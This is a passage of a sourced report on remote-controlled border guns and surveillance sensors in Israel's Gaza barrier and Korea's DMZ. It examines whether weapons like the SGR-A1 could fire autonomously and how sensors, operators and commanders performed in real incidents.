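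Without a list of shootings, outsiders can't check how often the lookouts were wrong. In April 2010, a 21-year-old Palestinian was shot dead at a protest in the no-go zone, and Bianca Zammit, a Maltese activist, was wounded in a separate incident while filming. Cook could not establish whether the remote guns or soldiers with rifles fired at demonstrators.

The zone was also unmarked, so a farmer could walk into it without knowing. Defense Industry Daily reports that a senior Israeli official told Defense News, an American trade paper, that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence". A lookout who accepts that rule already has a reason to suspect anyone she sees in the zone.

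### The plan for guns that fire by themselves

The army originally planned a "closed-loop" system that would need no human intervention, according to a 2007 Defense News report cited in *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (Shachtman, 2009). At first, a commanding officer would have to approve each shot, until the army's leaders trusted the sensor network and the young operators had enough training.

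The army seems never to have let the guns fire without an operator. Three years later, Haaretz found that firing required a commander's approval and the release of two safety catches. Israel Defense's *Courage Under Fire*, an article on the lookouts' work, also describes soldiers operating the guns from their units. The army has not explained why it kept human operators. One good reason appears in Shachtman's article, where the analyst Haninah Levine predicted that Palestinians would send unarmed civilians towards the fence to teach the army to ignore its alarms; a gun without an operator would have shot those civilians.

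The army's other aim was to keep infantry away from the fence, where militants could ambush patrols. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) reported that the system would protect the border without infantry, but Defense Industry Daily said that Israel would keep infantry in reserve. According to Vodka's *See-Shoot-Cry* (2010), the towers at first had only cameras, and operators who saw something suspicious sent ground troops to look. With a gun on the tower, the army could respond to some sightings without sending troops.

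Levine thought this was a mistake. He pointed to the Winograd Commission, which investigated Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon and blamed some of the failures on withdrawing soldiers from positions that the enemy could easily reach. He argued that the army's defence could be wrong even if its technology worked.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas began firing rockets at 6:29 that morning, and its fighters broke through the fence soon afterwards. About 5,600 attackers crossed in three waves, against just over 700 soldiers in the army's Gaza Division, according to Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said*. The German broadcaster DW reported that Israeli planners had expected an invasion from up to eight points, but Hamas had more than 60 routes.

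The attackers disabled surveillance cameras, communications and remote guns. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* says they used cheap drones against equipment on the $1.1 billion barrier. But a source told Israel Hayom (2025) that the suicide drones Hamas sent against the border defences did no significant damage. The two accounts may concern different drones. It is unclear how many guns the attackers disabled, or how early.

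The army's inquiry into the fall of Nahal Oz gives the best view of what happened in a control room. The base stood 850 metres from the fence. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* sets out the inquiry's timeline:

- 6:31: A lookout sees the first Hamas squad before it breaches the fence, and reports it.
- 6:33: Another lookout reports the first explosion at the fence.
- 6:38: A third reports a new breach. She and her colleagues try to get mortar fire from a nearby outpost, but communication problems and fighting there prevent it.
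- 6:42: The lookouts' platoon commander, Captain Shir Eilat, gives all forces a full picture of where the attackers are.
- 7:08: More than 40 attackers break into the base. Eilat hears them approaching and orders the lookouts to leave their positions.

The lookouts detected the attack and kept reporting it for more than half an hour. The timeline includes fire from tanks and aircraft but no shot from a remote gun. Perhaps the attackers had already disabled the guns near Nahal Oz, or perhaps nobody gave permission to use them.

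The officers who could have authorised a shot were soon out of reach. *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (Shoval, 2025) reports that the battalion commander was at home and arrived at about 7:15. His deputy, who was in charge of the sector, left the base to block the attackers' route to nearby communities and was shot in the head before 7:00. If the army still used the 2010 procedure, a lookout with a working gun and a clear target might have had nobody to authorise the shot, though the army may have had emergency rules that let somebody else decide.

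The lookouts had left their screens by 7:08, so it no longer mattered whether the guns worked. The attackers killed 53 soldiers at the base, including 16 lookouts according to Ynetnews, and kidnapped ten more.

### Failed equipment or too few soldiers?

The inquiries mostly support the view that the fence was breached because the garrison was too small, rather than because equipment failed, though at Nahal Oz the soldiers' lack of preparation mattered as much as their number. On this view, the army had relied on equipment to do something that required soldiers. If equipment failure were the explanation, better guns and tougher cameras might have held the fence.

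That morning the base had 162 soldiers, about half as many as on a weekday, because the army let many go home at weekends. Of these, 81 were combat soldiers, more than the 65 or so attackers in the first wave. But only one sentry guarded the gate, the machine guns were in a locked store, and the watchtowers were empty. When the rockets came, the soldiers ran to the shelters because nobody had trained them for a ground attack on the base. The command post was protected against rockets but not against attackers entering it.

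Ein Hashlosha, a kibbutz farther south, is a rough comparison. At 3 a.m. the division ordered troops to move away from the border, but by mistake the order did not reach the infantry and tank crews there. Zitun (2025) reports that they were still near the fence when the attack began and stopped a wave of attackers. This apparently saved the kibbutz, though the two places also differed in other ways.

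Even if the guns had worked, they would probably not have been enough to stop the attack. With one operator's seat in each of the four control rooms and two minutes for each authorisation, the army could have approved about 30 separate uses of the guns in the first 15 minutes (4 × 15 ÷ 2). A commander could have sped this up by giving one permission for many targets. But there would still have been thousands of people at dozens of breaches, and the attackers were also targeting the battalion rooms that controlled the guns.

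The explanations overlap, because an army that trusts its fence may post fewer soldiers behind it, but trust in the fence was only one reason for the small garrison. Before the army published its findings, Bob, in *What will IDF's October 7 probes discover about Israel's Gaza defense policies?*, expected it to blame over-reliance on the barrier. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reported a broader main finding, that the army had misread what Hamas wanted and could do. According to JNS, the army had obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. Ynetnews reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had also told the army, three months before the attack, to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank.

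The army conducted these inquiries into itself, and an expert committee appointed by the chief of staff judged only nine of them thorough and reliable, Ynetnews reports. The nine included the inquiry into the defensive concept on the Gaza border, but the committee rated the one on drones and other low-flying threats as only partial. The evidence on damage to the equipment is therefore weaker than the evidence on the garrison. The committee's report ended the army's internal investigations in November 2025, while the government was still putting off a state commission of inquiry, according to AFP's *Israel army chief urges 'systemic' probe into Oct 7 attack* (2025).

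### The fence since the attack

The army has since moved its soldiers forward. Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds serious failures in fatal friendly fire incident in Gaza* reports that in early 2026, four months into a ceasefire, troops were holding a buffer zone and a "Yellow Line" inside Gaza. Attackers would now meet soldiers before they reached the fence. Investigators of the friendly fire incident found missing firing approvals and skipped procedures at a sniper's position. The remote guns have one advantage here, because a sniper can physically fire without approval, whereas the Sentry Tech operator in 2010 needed an officer in another room to release a safety catch.

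The army also assigns soldiers to guard lookout posts, but more than a year after the attack, it left one on the Gaza border without guards for 12 hours, according to Ynetnews' *IDF lookout post on Gaza border was left unguarded for 12 hours*. The army called the lapse "a serious error" and sent combat soldiers to stay until the regular guards arrived.

The army has not said how many of the guns it has repaired or replaced, or whether it has changed who may authorise a shot. Israel's Army Radio has reported a plan to install Sees-Fires at checkpoints in the West Bank, according to Middle East Eye. The plan would put remotely controlled guns with live ammunition at places Palestinians have to pass through every day, so a lookout could no longer treat people as suspicious for approaching the gun.

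## Could the SGR-A1 fire without a human decision?

The Israeli army once planned to let its Gaza guns fire by themselves but seems never to have done so. South Korea's SGR-A1 is reputed to be able to fire by itself, though its maker, Samsung Techwin, denied this. The claim that it had a fully automatic mode rests mainly on a 2008 report that gives no source for it and on one reading of a remark by the project's leader. The claim is plausible because such a mode would not have been hard to add, but there is no public evidence that the South Korean army ever let the gun fire without an operator's command.

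### From the 2006 prototype to the 2010 trial

South Korea's government began funding the SGR-A1 in 2003. *Samsung Developing Armed Sentry Robot for Security Missions* (Crane) named Korea University as Samsung's partner and put the price at about $200,000 per gun. The Commerce Ministry unveiled the gun in September 2006, and its minister, Chung Sye-kyun, said it could replace soldiers in front-line units, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (Farivar, 2006) reported that the government would probably buy 1,000 for the border, the coasts and military airfields.

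StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that the army halted plans to replace guards along parts of the border after a year-long test that ended in autumn 2007, because the sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops. People on the project then reportedly began looking at foreign sensors. Only StrategyPage gives this account, but it would explain a delay. According to The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ*, the guns were due on the border in 2007, but the army was still testing them three years later.

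That later trial began in June 2010 at a guard post on the central border. Army Technology, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reported that tests would run until the end of the year. If the tests succeeded, the army would put the guns at guard posts along the whole 250 km border. Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* gave the price as $330,000, 65% more than the 2006 figure. It is unclear whether the $330,000 included the control equipment.

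The army has not published the results of the 2010 trial, and accounts of what happened next conflict. Velez-Green wrote in *The South Korean Sentry* (2015) that several of the guns were reportedly in operation. In 2017, SIPRI listed the gun as retired and never fielded in the DMZ, and said the army had also tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq. SIPRI may not have counted the 2010 trial as fielding.

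### Cameras, a loudspeaker and an optional gun

Samsung Techwin's sales brochure covers a model called the SGR-1, a name that news reports also used for the gun in the 2010 trial. Samsung Techwin's *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems* describes these parts:

- A surveillance module, with a low-light camera and a thermal camera, searches the area.
- A tracking module has its own low-light camera, a lamp for use in the dark and a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the target.
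- An acoustic device lets the operator talk to people and warn them, or drive them back with a very loud alarm.
- An optional weapon station holds a lethal or non-lethal weapon on a stabilised mount.

The two camera modules move independently, so one can follow a person while the other keeps searching for others. The tracking module can select its target automatically, or the operator can select it. Samsung Techwin claims that this arrangement leaves "no blind-spots", but a camera fixed in one place will have blind spots in hilly country.

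The operator works at a console linked to the gun by fibre-optic cable or radio. In the brochure's scenario, the operator fires to hold intruders back while a "strike team" is on its way. The machine detects and follows people, but soldiers still have to go and deal with whoever is there. Samsung Techwin advertises a saving in manpower because those soldiers can go straight to an alarm instead of patrolling.

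The SGR-A1 usually carried a Daewoo K3 light machine gun, according to Kumagai's 2007 IEEE Spectrum article, *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*. For the 2010 trial, Army Technology and Gizmodo also mention a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. The Commerce Ministry said in 2006 that the gun could fire rubber bullets instead.

Reports disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could warn people before firing. In March 2007, The Register wrote that Samsung had given no indication of a warning option, and inferred that the gun had no speakers or microphones. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ*, which closely resembles The Register's article, then stated as fact that the gun would have no speaker system. Both were probably wrong, because six months earlier a deputy minister, Lee Jae-Hoon, had listed voice recognition among the gun's built-in functions,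 and the later brochure includes the acoustic device.

### How far can it detect someone?

Published figures for the SGR-A1's range run from 500 metres to 4 km. The table adds figures from Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border*, which repeats reporting from the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, and from TribLive's 2013 article *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*.

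| Source | By day | At night | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry, in The New York Sun (2006) | 1.9 km | About 1 km | Telling people from vehicles |
| Tom's Hardware (2007) | 500 m | Not given | Detection with the colour camera |
| Computerworld (2010) | Over 3.2 km | Not given | Identifying and shooting a target |
| TribLive (2013) | 4 km | Not given | Detection |
| Velez-Green (2015) | 3.2 km | 1.6 km | Spotting a target |

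Some of these figures are compatible, because a camera can pick up movement at distances where software can't tell a person from a vehicle. Computerworld's figure is not believable as a firing range, since Velez-Green puts the machine gun's range at 800 metres. Computerworld probably reported the cameras' range as the gun's. Samsung Techwin's brochure gives no ranges.

The camera's range is longer than the gun's, which gives the operator time to think. On Velez-Green's figures, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second would take about 29 minutes by day, and nearly ten minutes at night, to get from the edge of the camera's range into the gun's range. Hills and undergrowth could remove most of that time. A man first detected 200 metres away and running at 4 metres a second would reach the gun in 50 seconds.

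### A password instead of a face

The SGR-A1's software tells humans apart from animals and objects, but it does not identify individuals. Unlike Red Wolf, it has no database of faces, and it has no card to compare a face with. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat every human in the DMZ as an enemy.

A person can escape that presumption by giving a spoken code. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes an attempt to identify the person by "voice recognition" and an access code. "Voice recognition" can mean recognising a speaker or recognising words, and checking a shared code requires only the second. Like a sentry's password, the code shows that someone has been told it, but not who he is. A North Korean infiltrator who had learned it would therefore pass, and a South Korean soldier would fail if he had forgotten it or couldn't hear the challenge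 over the wind.

There is little evidence for the code itself. Samsung Techwin's brochure mentions talking to people through the acoustic device but doesn't mention a code, so the army may have relied on the operator to ask for the password and listen to the answer. Stilwell (2021), in *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ*, also describes a gun that kills anyone who doesn't know the password, but his article adds no new evidence.

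A password protects the army's own patrols. Other people who might come into view have no way of knowing it:

- A defector from the North may be running, possibly from North Korean guards who are shooting at him, and may not stop to answer a loudspeaker.
- A lost civilian may not understand what the challenge is for. Velez-Green argues that there are no civilians in the DMZ and that most North Korean refugees go through China instead. "Most" still leaves some, and StrategyPage's complaint about the early sensors was partly that they missed refugees.
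- A soldier who wants to surrender can drop his weapon and raise his arms, which the software can reportedly recognise. A wounded one may be unable to do either.

A photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2012) shows the gun during a test with a man playing a surrendering enemy soldier. The software presumably recognised him, but he was standing in the open at a demonstration, which is little evidence of how it would perform at night with someone half hidden in bushes.

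In most accounts, the operator has to judge these cases. SIPRI describes an operator who takes over after an alert, speaks to the person, issues a warning, and decides from the reaction whether to shoot. It also reports that each gun needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. Army Technology reports that the operator could order the gun to fire if he failed to identify the threat by sound or video. Soldiers in Hebron, by contrast, had orders to phone the liaison office about anyone the system did not recognise.

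### What Samsung and its critics said

In 2006, Lee described the gun as having surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition "built into a single unit", which does not specify who gives the order to fire. Gibson, in *Should killer robots be banned?*, writes that Samsung Techwin openly advertised autonomous firing that year and later removed the references from its website. Gibson gives no source for this. An archived copy of the old page would be the best evidence in the dispute.

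In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told IEEE Spectrum that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes the word "should" to imply that the robot was able to decide. The word is weak evidence for that, because an engineer who had built a gun with no automatic mode could have said the same thing to explain why he left it out. Kumagai's abstract says only that the robot can fire "if necessary".

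Samsung gave the magazine Popular Science a firmer answer the same year. According to Velez-Green, the company insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. The Register likewise wrote that the system would alert human overseers, who would decide how to respond.

Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) made the clearest statement that the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. They wrote in *Autonomous Military Robotics* that either a soldier could fire the gun manually or the robot could fire it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Their statement has gained some authority because they were at California Polytechnic State University and wrote the report for the US Navy's research office. But the report is a broad survey of robot ethics with a few lines on the SGR-A1, and those lines cite no test, manual or interview.

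Lin and colleagues also wrote that no robot then in the field had "full autonomy in a wide context", and that many relied on human supervision to fire. This is compatible with their statement about the SGR-A1 if the gun had an automatic mode that nobody was using, or if they considered the DMZ too narrow a setting to count as a "wide context".

During the 2010 trial, Samsung Techwin spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Gizmodo's article on the trial also reported, despite a headline that suggested otherwise, that people controlled the weapons from a remote command centre. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2012 that the gun could fire "if a human grants the command" and called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon. In 2013 Samsung Techwin repeated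 to TribLive that a human in a remote bunker had to decide whether to fire.

### How much of the evidence is repetition?

Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, made the fullest case that the gun had an automatic mode in Lawfare, an American website on national security law. He concluded that the gun could probably run with a human on the loop. He cited Yoo's remark, the 2008 report, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, The Atlantic, the BBC, NBC and The Verge.

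Velez-Green did not say where any of the six sources he listed got the information. If several relied on the 2008 report, or on one another, the list could rest on a single unsourced sentence. None of the six had an obvious way to see the gun's software. He himself wrote that "we cannot be sure".

He also argued that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode, because of the bad publicity about killer robots. That is a good reason not to treat the company's denials as proof that the gun had no such mode. But the denials aren't evidence of a hidden mode either, since the company would also have denied having one if none existed.

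The opposing evidence has a similar weakness. SIPRI writes that the SGR-A1 can only alert an operator, citing a 2007 *Jane's Defence Weekly* article whose headline is about the Israeli guns at Gaza. SIPRI's figure of two people per gun comes from *Stars and Stripes* in 2010, the newspaper that interviewed Samsung's Huh. Most of the case for human control therefore originates with Samsung.

Samsung Techwin's brochure is the best document on the product. It describes a gun that tracks automatically but is fired by an operator, and it mentions no automatic firing mode. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* quotes similar sales literature that calls the gun a "remote controlled system". A company might omit an automatic mode from a brochure to avoid bad publicity, but it would then fail to advertise a feature that some armies might want to buy.

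Both sides may also be right, but about different versions. Lin and colleagues wrote about the SGR-A1 in 2008, while Huh was talking about the guns in the 2010 trial, which the press called the SGR-1. Samsung could have built an automatic mode into the prototype and removed it before the trial. This is a guess, but it would fit Gibson's story about the website. Someone may also have confused automatic tracking with automatic firing, which would be easy to do when reading a short press release.

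### Having a mode and being allowed to use it

The SGR-A1's hardware had almost everything needed for automatic fire. The tracking module followed a person and measured the distance, the mount aimed the weapon, and the operator fired it by sending an electronic signal from a console. For the gun to fire by itself, a program would only have to send that signal once the target was in range and had failed to give the code. Engineers could presumably have added this in a software update, unless the key that Samsung described physically cut the firing circuit. Knowing what the software could do would still not establish what the army allowed.

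If the gun had an automatic mode, the army's rules could forbid its use, but a commander could change those rules in a war. A gun with an unused automatic mode is therefore riskier than one without, even if soldiers operate both in the same way. South Korea has kept the rules for the 2010 trial secret. In every description of the trial, an operator gives the order to fire, and none reports that the gun fired at a real intruder.

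Velez-Green thought the army would have good reason to use an automatic mode. One operator might have to watch several guns, and attackers who crossed at many points at once could overwhelm him. A sniper could shoot and hide in the time it took to get permission to fire. Velez-Green also argued that, with Seoul only 35 miles south of the zone, guns that responded faster would make an attack more likely to fail and North Korea less likely to try one.

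The Register's article raises a good objection to this. A light machine gun on a fixed mount would be an easy target for artillery, tanks or even an infantry company's own weapons, so in a full-scale attack the SGR-A1 would serve mainly as a tripwire. If North Korea can destroy the guns before its infantry comes into range, letting them fire automatically adds little deterrence. The case for automatic fire is stronger against small raids, but an operator can handle those himself.

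Velez-Green accepted that an automatic gun might shoot the wrong person, and proposed two ways to shut the gun down. A "soft-kill" is a signal that the operator sends over the link to the gun, and a "hard-kill" is a switch on the gun itself. He acknowledged that either would probably come too late for the first victims. The soft-kill also fails if the link is down, and to use the hard-kill someone has to approach the gun while it is firing at people.

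### The Super aEgis II

The maker of the Super aEgis II has acknowledged that one of the gun's three settings is an automatic mode. SIPRI dates the gun to 2010, four years after the SGR-A1. Since another South Korean company built a gun with this mode so soon afterwards, it is more believable that Samsung could have built something similar, though this is not evidence that it did.

SIPRI relies on a single BBC article from July 2015 for the story that Dodaam added safeguards at buyers' request, and the claim that every customer keeps a human in the loop comes from Dodaam. The story is believable, since buyers who worried about mistakes would have had good reason to ask for a password, but no customer has publicly confirmed it. SIPRI names Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as reported buyers, which use the gun to guard air bases and other important sites.

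Sources disagree about where South Korea has used the turret, as they do about the SGR-A1. StrategyPage (2011) reported that the country had been installing the turrets along the DMZ, with human operators controlling whether they could fire. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* mentions only reported tests there, and SIPRI says that the army never fielded them in the zone.

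The Super aEgis II, the heavier weapon, weighs about 200 kg and carries a 12.7 mm machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher. Its turret can turn 60 degrees a second, so it needs three seconds to face the opposite direction. An operator supervising it in automatic mode would have very little time to notice and override a mistake.

Dodaam was reportedly also working on software to tell friend from foe by the features of a uniform, which could help the gun avoid shooting South Korean patrols without asking for a password. But a defecting North Korean soldier would probably be in uniform, so the software would classify him as a foe. It might also classify an infiltrator in a stolen South Korean uniform as a friend. An operator would still have to judge such cases, and he could do so only in a mode that required his decision before the gun fired. SIPRI does not report who in a customer's army can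 change the mode, or whether doing so requires the password.

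## What happened when sensors and remote guns on the Korean border were tested by events?

South Korea's army ended up with soldiers operating the sensors and guns on the border, rather than guns that find and shoot people by themselves. During the 2010s it put cameras and alarm sensors along the fence at the southern edge of the DMZ, and soldiers watch the screens and respond to the alarms. It also fitted some of its K-6 heavy machine guns so that soldiers can fire them from a control room. An exchange of fire and three border crossings tested this equipment between 2020 and 2022. Some device failed in each of the four incidents. In all three crossings, though, other equipment detected the man, and soldiers missed him, misread what they saw or were slow to act.

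The army has not published the results of the SGR-A1's 2010 trial, but SGR-A1s probably did not stand all along the fence by 2023. That year, *A Development Direction for Scientific Guard Systems* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), a journal article co-written by several army officers, recommended installing remote watch-and-shoot devices along the enemy's likely approach routes as a future improvement.

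### How the fence system works

The army calls the equipment a "scientific guard system". As Kwon and colleagues describe it, guarding the fence works in four stages:

1. Cameras watch the fence's weak points and the routes an infiltrator might take. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, in its *2020 Defence White Paper*, lists CCTV, mid-range cameras and thermal observation devices, which pick up body heat.
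2. Sensors on the fence, including a mesh of optical fibre, set off an alarm when someone cuts the fence or climbs over it.
3. Soldiers in situation rooms at the outposts watch the video and receive the alarms.
4. A squad on standby goes to the spot to capture or kill the intruder.

The sensors cannot tell a person from an animal, so they do only part of the detecting, and soldiers do everything else. Kwon and colleagues say that the outposts need almost as many soldiers as before, because men who once stood in guard posts with rifles now watch monitors, wait in the response squad or maintain the system.

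Yang, who covers the military for the Korean newspaper Asia Economy, reports in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that the contractors' systems failed the army's acceptance tests. He says the army then greatly relaxed its requirements because commanders at the time counted the installation as an achievement. He also criticises the systems' "detection range" of about 50 metres on the central and western fronts and 30 metres in the east, compared with a few metres at civilian airports. He seems to mean the length of fence that one alarm covers. If so, a squad responding to an alarm has to examine up to 50 metres of fence, possibly in the dark.

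Leaves hide people from the cameras between spring and autumn, and fog and rain make people much harder to detect. Storms also break the sensors. After heavy rain in August 2020, 15.9 km of the surveillance network was still out of order that November, according to Yang's *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored*. When a stretch fails, the army has to bring in other equipment or send soldiers back to the guard posts.

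### An alarm every four and a half minutes

Strong wind and birds landing on the fence can set off the alarm. Between February and June 2020, the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that each company outpost had a false alarm every 4 minutes 30 seconds on average, Yang reports. That comes to 320 a day.

Other counts are far lower. Kwon and colleagues cite army figures of 12,190 false alarms and errors between 2017 and June 2022, plus 811 breakdowns. The false alarms and errors average about six a day for the whole border. At the Joint Chiefs' rate, one outpost would pass the army's five-year total in 38 days. The army and the Joint Chiefs must have counted different things. The army may have recorded only alarms it blamed on faulty equipment, while the Joint Chiefs counted every alarm without an intruder. The Joint Chiefs also had a reason to find a high number, since Yang says they did the study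 to justify a successor system costing 270 billion won.

If the Joint Chiefs' figure is even roughly right, soldiers could not have investigated every alarm, and somebody in the situation room had to decide which ones to ignore. If a squad needed 20 minutes (an invented figure) to reach the fence, look around and come back, an outpost with 320 alarms a day would need four or five squads out around the clock.

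Ignoring an alarm is almost always the right decision. Kwon and colleagues count 17 defections to the South and two crossings to the North since 2012, or about two a year along the entire border, though they took these numbers from a Korean wiki. Even if both of a year's crossings happened at one outpost and set off the alarm, they would account for only two of its roughly 117,000 alarms that year. Soldiers who check an alarm find a bird or nothing, and they usually suffer no consequences if they ignore it. Kwon and colleagues write that some soldiers deliberately turn down the alarm and others become numb to it.

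Soldiers on the Korean fence lose time and sleep to false alarms, which gives them a reason to doubt the machine. The incentives are different in Hebron, where the Palestinian a soldier detains on a false red result suffers for the mistake.

### May 2020: the remote gun that would not fire

At 7:41 a.m. on 3 May 2020, a North Korean guard post fired four 14.5 mm rounds at a South Korean-manned post inside the DMZ, according to United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the armistice. Yang later obtained a detailed timeline of the response from military officials:

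- 7:45: After the post's commander presses the emergency bell, all his soldiers are in position.
- 7:51: His deputy finds three bullet marks on the outer wall.
- 7:56: The battalion commander, who is on his way to work, orders the post to return fire.
- 8:01 to 8:04: The post's commander tries to fire the K-6 by remote control. It doesn't fire, and three emergency repairs make no difference.
- 8:13: The regimental commander, watching over a video link, orders the soldiers to use a lighter machine gun, the K-3. They move it across the post and fire 15 rounds.
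- 8:18: The division commander orders them to fire a K-6 by hand, and they fire 15 more.

An earlier version of the story, Yang's *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire*, puts the order to use the K-3 at 8:03. The later time is more likely to be right, because United Nations Command also found that the South Koreans fired back after 32 minutes.

The step that failed was remote firing. The immediate cause was that the K-6's firing pin, the metal rod that strikes the cartridge, had broken. The pin is part of the gun rather than the remote controls, so a soldier standing behind the same K-6 could not have fired it either. The remote system is meant to keep soldiers from being hit, but according to Yang's earlier story, an assistant gunner made the repairs on the spot. It is unclear how soldiers fired a K-6 by hand 14 minutes after the last remote attempt. They may have replaced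 the pin or used a second gun.

People caused more of the delay than the gun did. The order to fire took 15 minutes to arrive, and the soldiers first tried to fire five minutes later. The broken pin and the wait for a new order added 12 minutes. The Joint Chiefs said that a battalion commander normally authorises heavy weapons such as the K-6, although the commander of a guard post may act first.

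A faster reply might not have been better. The Joint Chiefs judged the North Korean fire accidental, and a military official noted that it came around a shift change and that North Korean soldiers were walking about without helmets. United Nations Command could not determine whether the fire was deliberate, but found that both sides had broken the armistice. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense nevertheless called it a provocation in its white paper. If the Joint Chiefs were right, a gun set to return fire automatically would have responded to an accident within seconds.

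Soldiers have also fired these guns by accident. In January 2023 a soldier near the border fired four rounds from a KR-6, the remotely operated version of the K-6, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The newspaper also reported two accidental firings of K-6s at guard posts in spring 2025. A round from the first hit a reinforced door, which probably kept it from reaching North Korea.

### November 2020: the silent sensor

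At about 7 p.m. on 3 November 2020, a North Korean man in his late twenties, who said he was a former gymnast, climbed over the fence on the eastern front. Soldiers found him at around 10 a.m. the next day, WFAE (2020) reported. By then he was 1.5 km south of the fence, according to Yang's *The Military Didn't Know About the Defection for 3 Hours*.

When a North Korean man climbed the border fence, its sensors did not sound an alarm, according to The Korea Times' *Military inspects security posture following North Korean's border crossing* (2020). Part of the fence was pressed down where he had climbed, which should have set one off, the BBC's *North Korea defectors* reported. Three weeks later, the Joint Chiefs blamed loose screws. The army promised to check every sensor on the border, and an officer said it would use screws "that do not loosen", Global News reported.

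The loose screws explain the missing alarm but probably not the whole delay. Asia Economy's *Deployment of Inspection Team Related to Vietnam on the Eastern Front* ("Vietnam" is evidently a mistranslation) reported that soldiers watched through a thermal device in real time as the man climbed the fence. An inspection team was to find out why troops still set off late. The BBC says only that cameras picked him up later. If Asia Economy is right, the sensor failed to detect the man but soldiers saw him through the thermal device, and the slow response was a human failure.

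The screws were also a maintenance problem, and one harder to notice than a broken firing pin. Soldiers learn that a gun is broken when they try to fire it, but a failed sensor is as silent as a working one with nothing to detect, so they have to test it to find out.

### February 2021: ten sightings and two alarms

The next man swam for about six hours in a diving suit and flippers, landed on the east coast at 1:05 a.m. on 16 February 2021, and crawled through a drain under the coastal fence. The Joint Chiefs found that cameras had captured him ten times (The Korea Times, *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times*, 2021; Yang, *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*).

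| Time | Cameras | Alarms | What soldiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:05–1:38 | Coastal cameras, five times | Two | Dismissed one and missed the other |
| 4:12–4:14 | Fence cameras inland, three times | None | Did not notice him |
| 4:16–4:18 | Cameras at a control post, twice | Not reported | Saw him and reported him |

A soldier was adjusting the surveillance system when one of the alarms sounded, and he took it for an error. Another soldier missed the second alarm because he was on a work call, according to KPBS's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours* (2021). The first mistake is to be expected from someone used to false alarms, although a soldier changing a system's settings has an unusually good reason to think he set off the alarm himself. The second was a staffing problem, because a soldier who has to answer the phone can't give the screens his full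 attention.

The equipment contributed to the failure later, when the inland fence cameras recorded the man but raised no alarm (Han and Lee, 2021, *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*). A soldier would have had to notice him on the screen during those two minutes.

Even after a soldier had seen the man, it took 31 minutes for an alert to go out over the rapid alert system and 34 minutes for the division commander to hear of it. Troops caught him at 7:27, more than six hours after he had landed.

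No sensor covered the drain, and the army did not know it existed. It was one of three missing from the unit's list, and its barrier had corroded. In July 2020, the army had ordered units to inspect such drains after another man left for the North through one. Surveillance equipment recorded that man seven times, but sentries mistook him for floating debris, as Yang reported in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. Han and Lee say the 22nd Infantry Division, which guarded the swimmer's stretch of coast, had not carried out the inspections.

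The division was also stretched. The Joint Chiefs mainly blamed guards for not following procedure, but more careful guards would still have had 100 km to watch, 30 km of it land border and 70 km shore. Other divisions on the fence had 25 to 40 km each. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times* adds that this division had no brigade in reserve.

### January 2022: the squad that found nothing

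On 1 January 2022 a man crossed the same division's fence heading north. The Defence Ministry believes he was the gymnast going home. This time the soldiers responded to the alarm but failed to catch him.

A camera spotted the North Korean man at 12:51 p.m. near the Civilian Control Line, which restricts civilian access to the area south of the DMZ. *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* (Shim, 2022) reports that the army sent a warning message but did nothing more. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the fence and an alarm sounded. Six soldiers searched but found no trace of him.

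Three cameras recorded the defector five times, but the soldier watching the screens did not notice. The Joint Chiefs said the footage was blurred and that he had crossed behind a guard post. When soldiers then reviewed the recordings, they looked at the wrong minutes because the video's clock was set wrong. The Independent's *S. Korea military apologizes for defector's border crossing* (2022) reports the same explanation from the Joint Chiefs' director of operations.

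The detection and the alarm both worked, but errors by people and machines kept the soldiers from finding out what had caused the alarm. The squad missed any marks he had left, the monitoring soldier missed him live, and the check that should have corrected both mistakes failed because the clock was wrong. A squad that arrives after someone has gone sees much the same thing as a squad sent out because of the wind. Without the video, the squad had good reason to conclude that this was another false alarm.

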